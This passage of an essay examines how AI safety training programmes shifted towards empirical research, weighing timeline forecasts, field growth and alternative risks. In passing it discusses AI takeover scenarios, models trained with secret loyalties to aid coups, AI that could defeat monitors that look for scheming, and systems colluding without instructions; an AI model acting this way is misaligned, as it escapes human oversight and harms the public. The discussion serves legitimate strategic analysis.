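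Programmes did not simply supply what employers asked for. In the same counts, information security appears in 49% of AI companies' vacancies, more than anything else, while research appears in 37%. Yet *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of about three years of published material on hiring, reports that very few programmes train people for AI security. Employer demand may explain why programmes preferred experimenters to theorists, but not why they put so much of their effort into research.

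### Easy feedback and the streetlight

Better language models changed what a newcomer could do in a few months. Iterators learn from feedback, so they need a system that responds informatively to changes. In a discussion of MATS's admissions, one commenter argued that technical skill had become the bottleneck. The commenter said that the field had needed good conceptual work early on, but that most senior researchers now had more good ideas than they could carry out. Experiments had also become harder, because researchers had to work with complicated training set-ups to keep up with the latest models.

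Another commenter objected that senior researchers have always had more ideas than time, and that one of them had published a list of untried projects more than three years earlier. This is a good objection, because a long-standing surplus of ideas cannot explain a recent shift. The growing difficulty of experiments is a better explanation, though the commenter thought it applied to only some kinds of good alignment research.

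Critics argue that experiments on current models attract researchers because the work is tractable, popular and well funded, but that it misses the problems that will decide whether advanced AI is safe. They call this attraction to easy feedback "streetlighting", after the joke about a man who looks for his lost keys under a street lamp because the light is better there.

One critic thought that interpretability researchers mostly look for concepts people already understand, and that they were not moving towards harder questions fast enough. A harder question, the critic suggested, might involve an AI system that has no explicit grasp of probability theory but is learning many tasks that reward probabilistic reasoning, such as gambling games. The question would be whether an observer who sees only part of the system's internals could notice the concept forming before the system uses it openly.

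A defender of experiments replied that every topic is obscure until someone finds a way to study it. He guessed that only 100 to 1,000 people worldwide worked on interpretability full-time, which left many questions unstudied simply because nobody had got round to them. He also expected the most useful research to come from people who try something simple and get an unexpected result. The insecure-code experiment by Betley's team fits this description well.

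The two sides disagree about whether a series of such experiments can lead from today's models to the hard problems. The critic saw no reason to assume that a convenient path exists, while the defender thought it would be a shame to miss one because nobody looked. Either way, streetlighting, or researchers' preference for problems on which they could see themselves making progress, could have been enough to move the field towards experiments, even if nobody had a view about timelines.

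### The dispute over MATS

Kidd's November 2025 post *AI safety undervalues founders* drew the sharpest debate about the shift. He argued that the field gives too little status to people who start organisations, and he dismissed the worry that rapid growth would lower its quality. In the discussion under the post, he added that the bar at MATS had risen with every programme for four years.

Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind the forum LessWrong, thought the opposite was obvious. He wrote that the quality of the median fellow had fallen for several cohorts, and that by the end of a programme half the fellows could not really explain why AI might be an existential risk. They might be better machine-learning researchers, but he considered them worse contributors to the field.

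Kidd replied that MATS had accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025. It had accepted every would-be mentor in summer 2022 but only 27% for winter 2026. Fellows' coding scores, mentors' ratings and job placements had all improved. He rejected the claim about half of the fellows, but he would bet that the average fellow now spent much more time on experiments, relative to reading about strategy, than three years earlier. He thought this was good. The share of strong Connectors seemed to have fallen, although he believed their number had generally grown with the programme.

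Habryka was unimpressed by the acceptance rate, because a prestigious route into highly paid machine-learning jobs will attract many applicants whatever their motives. He guessed that mentors' ratings had risen because more mentors now wanted only machine-learning skill. Kidd said this was basically correct and that he saw it as a strength of the programme.

Habryka and Kidd agree about much of what happened but disagree about how much it matters that fellows understand the danger. Habryka expects people who do not care about the danger to follow pay and prestige. Kidd pointed out that most of the technical mentors Habryka rates highly also look mainly for research ability and think people can learn strategy on the job.

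Neither offered a measurement of what fellows know. Someone who took part in both the fourth and eighth MATS programmes gave each side some support. They said that a few people in the eighth seemed never to have thought about existential risk, but most were very concerned about it. To them, the eighth group seemed slightly weaker overall, although the fourth had more very incompetent people.

MATS's growth could also explain part of what Habryka saw. Another commenter noted that the first cohorts drew on people who had been interested in AI safety for years. Once those people had taken part, larger cohorts had to include more newcomers. This would have happened even if MATS had kept the same balance of theoretical and empirical mentors.

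A MATS mentor made a different criticism. This mentor cared less about whether fellows worried about extinction than about whether they wanted to understand how intelligence works, and saw little sign of that curiosity in the posters at the end of a recent programme. A large majority of the projects looked shallow. The mentor had once spent a three-month internship mostly thinking about AI safety, produced only a few blog posts, and believed it had led to deeper work later. Doing the same would be risky for today's fellows, because their careers benefit most from projects that are easy for others to assess. For the latest cohort, the mentor picked people who seemed happy to think for the whole period without producing much.

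There is independent evidence of this pressure. *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* reports that publication record was an obstacle for more than 60% of fellows at the end of the programme. The employers in Barnes's survey strongly advised job-seekers to publish their work. The managers Teichman interviewed trusted direct experience of a candidate more than publications, but an unknown newcomer has little else to offer. The need for work to show presumably grew as places became scarcer, so it can help explain a change over time. It works against theory in particular because a ten-week fellowship is seldom long enough to prove anything important.

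Another critic accused MATS of removing nearly all the mentors who worked on real problems. Kidd replied that the critic meant two mentors, both of whom had a lot of support from PIBBSS, and that MATS had consulted experts in their field. The critic confirmed he meant those two, admitted he knew no details and praised the way MATS is run. But he still held Kidd responsible for research priorities that most of the field shares.

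MATS makes some allowance for unpopular research. In one selection round, it generally accepted would-be mentors whom its advisers rated 7 out of 10 or higher, then added some rated between 5 and 7, partly to offset the advisers' biases.

### Money and status

Funders also preferred established directions. The funders yams and colleagues interviewed in 2024 thought there were plenty of talented independent researchers, but they wanted more proposals on a few existing lines of work and fewer speculative new agendas. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* estimates that one foundation, Coefficient Giving, probably provides well over half of the philanthropic money in AI safety, which makes funders' preferences very influential.

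AI companies also influence the direction of training. A commenter under Kidd's post argued that ordinary start-ups learn from the market whether they are useful, whereas AI safety non-profits are guided by funders, AI companies and prestige in the San Francisco Bay Area. He thought the companies largely controlled that prestige too. Researchers can also do some work only inside a leading company. One example from the 2025 interviews is building a safety measure into a commercial model without making the model worse at following instructions or writing code. The influence of access to computing power on trainees is harder to judge, because neither the interviews nor the job data measure it.

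Clay, who compiled the dataset of fellows, described a feedback loop that could sustain the concentration on research, whatever first caused it. In August 2025 he counted more than 20 full-time fellowships and knew of only three for people who did not want to be researchers. People who get into a fellowship are more likely to stay in the field, so researchers make up a large share of the candidates for every kind of job. Newcomers see this and conclude that they should enter the field through research. Employers then treat a research fellowship as a sign of commitment, even when hiring a manager, which gives newcomers another reason to apply for one.

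Clay based this on about 30 hours of research and conversations with people in the field, and he claimed only moderate confidence. To illustrate the last step, he compared two candidates for a senior management job, one who had become a research manager after doing MATS and one with a business degree who had managed people at a technology company. He thought many employers would see the former fellow as more committed to the mission. Someone with a lot of hiring experience replied that they would also choose the former fellow, but for a different reason. They thought a researcher can learn to manage, while a manager is unlikely to learn enough about the technology to set good priorities. If other employers think the same way, raising the status of managers will do little to break the loop.

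The loop works like Arthur's model of competing technologies and also needs an initial push. It can explain why research crowds out management and advocacy, but not why experiments crowd out theory, since a theory fellowship could be just as prestigious. It also seems possible to break the loop, since there were roughly 15 to 20 governance and policy fellowships by spring 2026, and MATS has since added its track for founders.

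### How much did short timelines contribute?

Some people argue openly from the scenario. A commenter on *Broad Timelines* (2026) wrote that most people should focus on short timelines because work aimed at them has more leverage. But the comment came after the shift, and it does not show that mentors or programme staff had reasoned the same way. Kidd's plans fit the scenario poorly. In his post he discussed making the field ten to a hundred times larger over eight years, which is longer than someone convinced that transformative AI will arrive within five would expect to have.

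The evidence that the type of AI in the scenario influenced training is much stronger than the evidence that the date did. Employers wanted experimenters because they had questions about current models, and funders preferred existing research directions. Almost none of the reasons they gave depend on when transformative AI arrives. Someone who expected it in 2045, built from much larger language models, could have made every decision that MATS describes.

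Short timelines may still have had an indirect effect. A company that expects rapid progress may hire a larger safety team, and a donor who expects it may give sooner. Both create jobs for experimenters, so what looks like ordinary demand from employers is partly a result of short timelines. But short timelines probably did more to make the field bigger than to make it experimental. They seem to be a contributing cause of the shift rather than the main one, because training would most likely have moved in the same direction, if more slowly, once good models were available and companies were hiring people to study them.

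The timing of events will not settle the matter, because ChatGPT appeared, forecasts shortened and AI companies expanded within the same few years. Other evidence could separate the causes:

- **Mentors' forecasts.** MATS could ask mentors when they expect transformative AI and compare the answers with their research. If those who expect it in 2045 run experiments as often as those who expect it in 2030, the date is not driving their choice.
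- **Old admissions records.** These would show whether theoretical mentors stopped applying, advisers began to rate them lower, or applicants lost interest in them. The number of theory applicants on MATS's 2026 waiting list suggests that a lack of interest is not the whole explanation.
- **A longer theory fellowship.** A funder could offer two years' support with no required publications. If many strong applicants came forward who would otherwise have done experiments, then short placements and the need for visible results had been keeping them out of theory.
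- **A change in forecasts.** If timelines lengthened while AI companies went on hiring, programmes that had been responding to timelines would begin to train more theorists. Programmes that had been following the jobs would carry on as before.

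## How likely is it that the assumed scenario is wrong?

The short-timeline scenario assumes both that transformative AI will arrive within about five years and that it will grow out of today's language models, with misalignment (AI systems pursuing goals their developers did not intend) as the main danger. The effect on researchers' skills depends on which assumption is wrong. If language models take until 2045 to transform society, a researcher trained to test them will have more time than she expected, and most of her skills will still apply. If a different kind of AI transforms society by 2030, she will have the wrong skills and little time to learn others.

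### When forecasters expect transformative AI

In *Broad Timelines*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord forecasts when AI will be doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress and be able to take over the world if misaligned. In March 2026, his median was 2038, and his 80% interval ran from 3 to 100 years away. He thought such AI had about a one in five chance of arriving within five years, so in his view a bet on it arriving that soon will probably fail.

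Ord also examines a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project and was lead author of *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI progress runs out of control in 2027. The forecast was for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. By Ord's reading, Kokotajlo gave it a 28% chance of arriving in the current US presidential term, which ends in January 2029, 35% in the next term, 13% in the one after that, and 24% later still. He thought 2028 was the most likely single year, but gave only a 27% chance that such AI would arrive by then. His median was 2030. So even one of the best-known believers in short timelines gave the five-year bet only slightly better than even odds.

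Ord thinks everybody should have a distribution roughly this wide, because well-informed people disagree and nobody has good grounds to assume the others are all wrong. But some of the disagreement comes from definitions. The research group AI Impacts surveyed 1,580 AI researchers at the end of 2024, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio. The researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When AI Impacts asked about automating every occupation instead, the 50% date was 2098, although a machine that can do every task can presumably do every job. Only about 10% of the people invited replied, and researchers at the leading AI companies were probably under-represented.

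The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* uses a demanding definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI): a commercial system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. In April and May 2026 the institute asked its panel how likely it was that most panellists would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. The median expert said 80% and, assuming it happens, gave a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters, who have strong records of predicting world events, also said 80% and gave 2047 as their median year.

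Those dates leave out the 20% chance that it does not happen this century. Multiplying the probabilities by 0.8 to account for this gives an overall chance of 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. These figures are approximate because they treat the medians of separate answers as if one person had given them all. Even so, they place the panel's typical expert much further from the short-timeline scenario than Ord is.

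Members of the forecasting site Metaculus expect AGI sooner. Ord cites a graph in which their average expected wait fell from about 50 years to about 5 over five years. In July 2026, the site listed October 2032 as the forecast date for the first general AI system. Its definition includes a robot that can assemble a complicated model car, so AI that only works on computers could arrive earlier.

### Forecasts moved in both directions

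Kokotajlo's median was 2027 when he started writing *AI 2027* and 2028 by the time it came out in April 2025. Less than a year later it was 2030, though for a slightly different milestone. Ege Erdil, a researcher known for long timelines, has instead moved his forecasts earlier since 2023. His median for the full automation of remote work is now 2045.

During 2026, timelines mostly moved earlier. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. This milestone is reached when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported slightly shorter timelines again in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They also admitted a serious weakness in their original method, which extrapolated the length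 of programming tasks that AI can complete. Nobody knows how long a task an automated coder would have to complete, or whether any finite length would be enough.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in December 2025 that AGI could be five to ten years away. By May he was talking about 2030, and in October he said 2028 or 2029, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*. He has acknowledged using some urgent language to make governments and the public take AI more seriously, which is a reason not to rely heavily on the exact years.

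The largest revision came on 10 November 2026. In August, Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive before 2029, meaning a system so capable that an AI company would rather fire all its human researchers than have the best in the world and no AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect such a system in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows progress substantially. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Lifland's median for the superhuman researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027. A forecast that moved three years in about three months is a poor basis for choosing a course of study that takes longer than that to complete.

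### How much weight to give the November forecasts

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was the biggest reason for the revision. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at the company. They estimated that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. They were confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause this, and they saw no significant bottleneck that would stop the acceleration. Human researchers remained in control of the work.

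METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the extra speed. The extra speed is 0.9 times the old rate, so AI alone would raise Anthropic's pace to about 1.7 times its historical rate (1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72). Lifland and colleagues use the same figure. In August, even their most aggressive model gave a speed-up that large by November less than a 4% chance. They then kept only the versions of their model in which it does occur, and the median arrival date for the superhuman researcher in those versions was February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

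Outsiders can check very little of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers. METR also warns that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. The forecasters rushed their post out and could not say with confidence why their earlier model had been badly wrong, so the model may also be wrong about what happens next.

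Evidence from other companies points the other way. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares forecasts with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI in their own work. He finds that the tasks AI can complete there are much shorter than benchmark trends imply, and that at OpenAI the gap widened between June and October. He thinks benchmarks favour tidy tasks because machines must be able to grade them. But he uses little or no data from Anthropic, while METR studied no other company. Naam and METR could both be right if Anthropic is ahead, or if faster progress on benchmarks has not yet made AI much better at long, messy projects.

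People who expect short timelines also disagree with each other. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger thezvi thinks a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is somewhat less likely than not and worries that some people are overreacting. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that even among people who fear AI takeover, few expect a catastrophe within months, and most think it is more likely to be a few years away.

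The long forecasts have problems too. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored predictions against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters had underestimated it most, experts less so, and the heads of AI companies had been only a little too optimistic. Experts on the Forecasting Research Institute panel also tended to underestimate progress. They predicted that by the end of 2026 AI would complete 3.4-hour software tasks with 80% reliability, but METR had already measured 3.1 hours for one model on 8 May, while the survey was still open.

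Given this evidence, an even chance that transformative AI arrives within five years seems a reasonable judgement, though someone who trusts METR's unpublished evidence could reasonably go much higher. The public evidence is far too weak to treat the five-year date as settled.

The assumed timing could also be wrong if people deliberately slow AI down. Lifland's team wants an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a voluntary global slowdown this autumn. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while President Trump and the head of the chipmaker Nvidia did not. If the slowdown happens, safety researchers will have more years to work, and the field will need people who can check that companies and countries comply.

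### A new kind of AI

There are far fewer forecasts for the second bet. Voss (2026) reports in *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* that in March 2025, 76% of 475 AI researchers told the AAAI, a leading professional association, that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. But they answered before most of the progress behind the November forecasts. Scaling current approaches is also narrower than building on language models, since companies keep adding new training methods.

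Hassabis's view is more useful evidence because he expects AGI soon and still sees large gaps in today's models. He says they lose track of information over long tasks, make basic errors of logic and do not automatically learn from new experience. Researchers might close these gaps by adding to language models or by replacing them.

The two bets are linked because the later AI arrives, the more time the technology has to change. Ord points out that large language models did not exist nine years before he wrote, so the core technology could well have changed again by 2035. AI that arrives in 2028 will almost certainly have started from language models. Even then, AI systems that take over research could find a different design within months, and people who understand only the old one would be less helpful when the danger is greatest.

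Among safety researchers, Steven Byrnes has made perhaps the most developed case for a new paradigm. In *Foom & Doom* (2025), he argued that the most dangerous AI will come from an undiscovered learning method that is closer to the way brains learn. A small team might then get from unimpressive results to superintelligence with little warning. Such a system could keep learning after its release, so safety test results might be out of date within days. It might not reason in readable sentences, which would defeat monitors like Hanna's that look for scheming in what a model writes. Safety work on it would require knowledge of reinforcement learning, mathematical learning theory and some neuroscience. Researchers would still benefit from knowing how to design a clean experiment, but their familiarity with language models might no longer be useful.

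### Other dangers from language models

Misuse is a danger even when AI does exactly what its user wants. Someone with a little laboratory training might ask a model why their virus cultures keep dying and get the practical advice an experienced colleague would give. *Virology Capabilities Test* (Götting, Medeiros et al., 2025) tested this kind of knowledge. Expert virologists with internet access answered about 22% of the questions in their own specialities correctly, while OpenAI's o3, now an old model, scored about 44% overall. The biologist Kevin Esvelt, who co-founded SecureBio, a non-profit behind the study, is among the most prominent people warning about engineered pandemics.

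A good score on a test does not prove that a novice could make a virus, because laboratory work also takes practice and materials. But if AI does let novices make one, training models to refuse will be only part of the defence. Companies that sell DNA will have to screen orders, and health agencies will have to detect outbreaks early. This work requires virologists, epidemiologists and people who know how to regulate laboratories.

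AI could also help a small group seize power. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025) set out the argument most fully in *AI-Enabled Coups*. A would-be dictator has always needed soldiers and officials, who can refuse to obey him. If AI systems loyal only to him can do the work of these people, he no longer needs their consent. The systems could be openly loyal to the head of a company or government, or someone could build in a secret loyalty during training. A few people could also keep the most powerful systems to themselves.

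Experimenters could help find secret loyalties, but they cannot decide who should be allowed to command an army of AI systems or how courts should restrain that person. Constitutional lawyers, security specialists and people who have worked in government are better prepared for this work. Mother Jones reports that Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who sits on OpenAI's board, said in November that there was a "reasonable chance" of a disaster within six months that kills very large numbers of people, or of the overthrow of a government. It is unclear from the quoted remark whether people or AI systems would carry out the overthrow.

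Finally, harm could come from many AI systems interacting, even if each one is safe when tested alone. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025), the standard account, distinguishes failures of coordination between systems with the same goals, conflict between systems with different goals, and unwanted collusion. For example, pricing systems at rival firms could learn to keep prices high without anybody telling them to, or thousands of trading systems could respond to one another's sales and crash a market. Researchers who evaluate one model at a time would miss both problems. Studying them requires game theory, economics and experience in securing large networks.

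These three dangers threaten existing skills less than a new paradigm would, because they could all involve language models. An experimenter could test a model's knowledge of virology or put a hundred copies of it into a simulated market. She would need to work with people from other fields, but would not have to retrain from scratch.

### What follows for the scenario as a whole

The scenario is right only if transformative AI comes soon, grows out of language models, and has misalignment as its main danger. Suppose, for illustration, that if transformative AI does come soon, there is a 70% chance that the other two conditions hold. Multiplying this by Ord's 20% for timing gives the scenario a 14% chance of being right. Someone who puts 80% on timing gets 56%, so there is still a 44% chance that at least one part is wrong. An experimenter's skills are less likely to lose most of their value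 than the scenario is to be wrong, since many of them would still be useful if transformative AI came late or the main danger were different.

| Bet | How it could fail | Early sign | Skills that would become scarce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformative AI comes within five years | Progress slows by itself | AI companies' progress falls back to its earlier pace for a year or more | Long-term theory, building research fields |
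| Transformative AI comes within five years | Companies or governments slow it down | Binding limits on training, with inspections | Treaty verification, diplomacy, chip tracking |
| It grows out of language models | A new design overtakes them | A system that keeps learning after release outperforms language models with much less computing power | Learning theory, reinforcement learning, neuroscience |
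| Misalignment is the main danger | People use AI to make biological weapons | Novices with AI succeed at laboratory work that novices without it cannot do | Virology, epidemiology, DNA screening |
| Misalignment is the main danger | A small group uses AI to seize power | Leaders keep the best systems to themselves and refuse outside audits | Constitutional law, information security, government experience |
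| Misalignment is the main danger | Many systems do harm together | Systems from different companies collude without instructions | Game theory, economics, network security |

The ways the scenario could fail come from the forecasts and studies described above, but all the entries in the last two columns are judgements. No survey shows how many safety researchers already have each skill, and some of the early signs might appear too late to train anyone new.

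## Should the field train for short timelines anyway?

An unlikely scenario can still deserve most of a field's effort. Suppose transformative AI has a one in five chance of arriving within five years, and an extra researcher would do five times as much good if it does. Short timelines then account for more of the researcher's expected impact (0.2 × 5 = 1) than all longer ones combined (0.8 × 1 = 0.8). People in the field use "leverage" to mean the difference one more person's work makes if a given timeline turns out to be correct. In *What timelines to act on*, Oscar Delaney lists arguments about leverage in both directions and thinks the ones for short timelines are slightly stronger. He also agrees with the case in Ord's *Broad Timelines* for forecasts that cover a wide range of dates.

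### Leverage in early and late futures

The simplest argument for doing so is that fewer people will have worked on the problem if timelines are short. If AI transforms the world in 2028, only people who already work on safety and a few who join soon will have had a chance to help. By 2040, governments and large companies will probably have taken up the problem, so one more person will matter less. How much less depends on how fast the field grows. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note by the philosopher William MacAskill and Mia Taylor, estimates that effective altruism has grown by 10% to 25% a year. At those rates, a community grows to between two and six times its size in eight years.

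Growth is also a reason to care about long timelines, because someone who joins now can train others, who train others in turn. Delaney adds that many people in AI safety are young and will have more influence later. Even if timelines are short, experimenters aren't necessarily the scarcest people. Delaney's example of work that can matter on very short timelines is policy and governance inside AI companies. In the job-board data, those companies advertised more posts in information security than in research.

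People can also plan better for the near future. The leading AI systems of 2028 will probably come from today's companies and resemble today's models, so a researcher can already test her ideas on similar systems. To prepare for 2045, she would have to guess at the technology, the companies and perhaps the country involved. Ord called this problem nearsightedness in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014). He imagined someone who spends ten years making self-improving AI safer and then learns that a different part of the problem mattered more. He thought specific research done decades too early could plausibly be worth less than a tenth of the same research done later.

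That is a good reason to run experiments now if AI is near. If it is far off, Ord advised starting with general-purpose resources such as money, influence and recruits, which can go to whatever turns out to matter. He thought effective altruists might be making a mistake by building up specialists in a single risk.

Early futures may also be more dangerous, because society has had less time to prepare. If AI has a 20% chance of arriving early, and the risk of catastrophe is 30% if it does and 5% if it arrives later, the total risk is 10%, and six of those ten points come from early arrival (0.2 × 0.30 = 0.06, against 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04). If the risks were 90% and 80% instead, early arrival would account for only 18 points out of 82. The argument for focusing on short timelines is therefore stronger for people who think catastrophe is fairly unlikely. Delaney notes that those who think it very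 likely may prefer to work on long timelines, since most futures in which humanity survives could be ones with more time.

In the Forethought note, MacAskill and Taylor point out that preventing an AI takeover is worth more if the future that follows would go well. They think it would go best if AI companies fully automate their research around 2035, because society would have had longer to prepare than in 2027 and authoritarian governments would have less control over AI than they might in 2045. By Taylor's estimates, the future would be worth 29% more if this happened in 2035 rather than 2027, and by MacAskill's, 54% more. Work aimed at 2027 would therefore have to reduce the risk of takeover by that much more to do as much good as work aimed at 2035. They admit that they might have ranked 2027 first on another day, so the percentages deserve little weight.

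On takeover risk, they find it plausible that experienced researchers who can start at once should aim at early timelines. They think funders should aim closer to 2035, because large sums take time to spend well. For preventing coups and other harms that could spoil the future even without a takeover, they lean towards 2045. The case for short timelines is strongest for people who already have the skills. It is weaker for a student entering a fellowship, and weakens further with each year of training the student needs.

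Delaney's tentative compromise is to plan for the 30th percentile of one's forecast, the date by which one thinks there is a 30% chance that AI will have arrived. That date is around 2033 for Ord, early 2029 for Kokotajlo (as Ord read him in March), and the mid-2040s for the typical expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel. They were forecasting somewhat different things, but people who follow the same rule could end up with very different training plans.

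### A master's degree as a test case

*Timelines to what?* (tlevin, 2026) illustrates the role of leverage with the example of someone deciding whether to spend 2027 and 2028 on a master's degree in public policy. The degree would make her 40% more effective every year afterwards until the end of 2036. If she assumes that AI will arrive at the end of 2033, the two options are tied, because she gets seven years of work without the degree or five years at 1.4 times the effect with it.

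*Timelines to what?* then replaces the single date with a spread of dates for the most important decisions about AI. It uses rough figures from Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, who put 15% of the importance before 2029, 25% in 2029–2032, 20% in 2033–2036 and 40% later. If the student's work counts in proportion to these figures, she scores 60 points by 2036 without the degree (15 + 25 + 20) and 63 with it (1.4 × 45), so she should enrol.

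Next, tlevin gives work before 2029 triple weight because it is more neglected and easier to aim. Her score without the degree rises to 90, while her score with it stays at 63. The degree would now have to double her effectiveness to be worth taking. Weighting the early work by only 1.2 would have produced a tie. The result therefore depends on a weight that nobody has measured well. The factor of three came from an internal survey that asked a slightly different question, and tlevin says it may be totally wrong.

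### The asymmetry argument

Delaney also gives a reason, independent of leverage, for starting with short-timeline work. If AI is close, people who prepared for the long term will have no time to change plans, but if it is far off, people who began with urgent work will have years to do so. It therefore seems safer to begin with the urgent work and move on if there is time. If this asymmetry holds, the field can train nearly everyone for one scenario at little risk.

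The case for training for short timelines anyway holds only if the field learns in time that AI is far off, people can use the extra years to retrain, no essential work takes years of uninterrupted effort, and the people and money are still available.

Each year without transformative AI will prove the earliest forecasts wrong, but a few such years would not show that there is plenty of time left. Ord gives transformative AI a 20% chance of arriving in the first five years and a 30% chance of arriving in the seven after that. If it has not arrived by 2031 and he has learned nothing else, he should then give it about a 27% chance of arriving in the next five years (0.30 × 5/7 ÷ 0.80), assuming the 30% is spread evenly. That is higher than the chance he gave the first five. A field that trains for short timelines whenever the five-year chance is at least 20% might therefore do so for a very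 long time. The argument needs a rule for when to switch, and Delaney does not offer one.

Forecasts can give earlier warning, but they may still leave little time even after they lengthen. Greenblatt (2025) judged very short timelines less likely after GPT-5 came out slightly below trend and progress that year looked slow. In his reply to Ord's 2026 essay, he still gave a 50% chance that AI research would be fully automated within five years. By that forecast, anyone who responded to the 2025 news by starting a five-year doctorate had roughly an even chance of finishing too late.

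The field also gets the extra years only if advanced AI arrives later than expected. If a new kind of AI overtakes language models in 2029, the field will have specialists in the wrong system and no time to retrain them.

If AI really is far off, there is plenty of time to retrain. Someone who starts a five-year doctorate in 2031 would finish two years before Ord's median date. But the little evidence on how long the skills take to learn suggests that mathematicians can pick up experiments faster than experimenters can pick up mathematics. Scientists from other fields felt that they had learned the basics of empirical safety work in ARENA's few weeks, whereas learning to prove new theorems usually takes years. If so, a field with some spare theorists could move them to experiments at fairly short notice, though they would still be novices when the field most needed experience.

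The requirement that nothing essential takes years of unbroken effort is the hardest to meet. Delaney concedes that nobody can rush community building at the end. A community that grows by 20% a year is 6.2 times its original size after ten years, but only 2.5 times if it starts growing five years late. Training works similarly, because a subject's students become its next teachers. If programmes stop producing theorists for five years, they will have few new mentors for the theorists they want to train afterwards. Even Greenblatt, who favours a focus on short timelines, thinks too little effort goes into recruiting and developing people who care about the long-term future, and that programmes like MATS only partly fill the gap.

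It is harder to say whether research itself needs so long. Ord compared research to building a skyscraper, where builders must finish the structure of one storey before starting the next. He was less certain of this than of the other effects in his essay, and the business examples he knew of took a couple of years at most.

In a July 2026 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast (Wiblin, 2026), Ord gave an example from the Cold War. The United States and the Soviet Union wanted to reduce their bomber fleets, but each needed proof that the other was complying. Eventually somebody thought of sawing the planes in half and leaving the pieces where the other side's spy planes could see them. Ord thinks ideas like this come only after long thought, and that many people who call an AI treaty impossible to verify have considered the question for less than a day. The example is a good reason to start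 early, but one anecdote can't establish how many years are enough.

The field could also run out of people and money. In *Broad Timelines*, Ord warns that those who work on AI risk may look discredited if many years pass without the transformation they talked about. MacAskill and Taylor, in the Forethought note, expect the safety community to be fairly rich if AI comes soon, because it has invested in leading AI companies. They also think those companies are more likely to lose much of their value if timelines are long. The field might therefore lose the money to retrain people just as it learns that they should retrain. Empirical researchers would then have good alternatives, because ordinary technology companies also want people who can build and train models.

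The asymmetry is a sensible tie-breaker for someone choosing between two first jobs, but a poor reason for a whole field to postpone slow work, because starting late does the most harm if timelines are long enough for that work to produce results.

### What a five-year project is worth

Ord argues in *Broad Timelines* that people give up on slow projects too easily. A book, for example, takes about five years to plan, write, publish and have an effect. He gives transformative AI a one in five chance of arriving first, so the book keeps 80% of the expected value it would have if AI were no concern. More generally, a project that takes T years to have an effect keeps a share 1 − F(T) of its expected value, where F(T) is the chance that AI arrives within T years.

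The same formula can compare a two-year training plan with a five-year one. Ord gives AI a 10% chance of arriving within three years and a 20% chance within five. Greenblatt gives the full automation of AI research, which would probably come before Ord's milestone, a 25% chance within two and a half years and a 50% chance within five. The two-year figures below assume that the risk is even from year to year within each forecast's shorter period.

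| Forecast | Value a two-year plan keeps | Value a five-year plan keeps | Extra value the five-year plan needs to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord | 93% | 80% | 16% |
| Greenblatt | 80% | 50% | 60% |

However, the formula makes long training look better than it is, because it counts all the value as arriving at once. That is roughly right for a book, but a researcher contributes year by year. If she takes the longer training, she loses three years of work even if AI never arrives.

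Suppose she counts only the twelve years to 2038. With no risk from AI, the shorter plan leaves her ten years of work and the longer one seven, so the longer training has to make her 43% more effective each year to match the shorter plan. Under Ord's forecast, again with the risk spread evenly between his dates, she can expect 7.17 working years before AI arrives with the shorter plan and 4.55 with the longer one, which raises the required gain to 58%. Most of this gain would be needed even without AI, because the longer training leaves fewer years for work. A doctorate requires a smaller gain, because doctoral students do research while they train.

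A 58% gain is a lot to expect from three extra years of study, but Ord thinks people's best option is often several times better than their second best. He guesses that when someone's best option would take five to ten years to produce results, it remains their best about half the time after they account for AI timelines. Such options include doing a doctorate, founding a research field and training promising students. He recalls that about ten years ago Allan Dafoe was trying to found a field Ord had never heard of, called AI governance. It now has hundreds of practitioners, and many governments want their help.

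Ord admits that the chance of finishing too late is only part of the calculation. Safety work is more neglected now than it will be later, and he thinks this sometimes matters more. If work counts three times as much in futures where AI arrives within five years (the factor tlevin applied to the years before 2029), a five-year project keeps 57% of its value rather than 80% (0.8 ÷ (0.2 × 3 + 0.8)). It would still be the better choice if it were twice as good as the quick alternative.

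### Does short-timeline work transfer?

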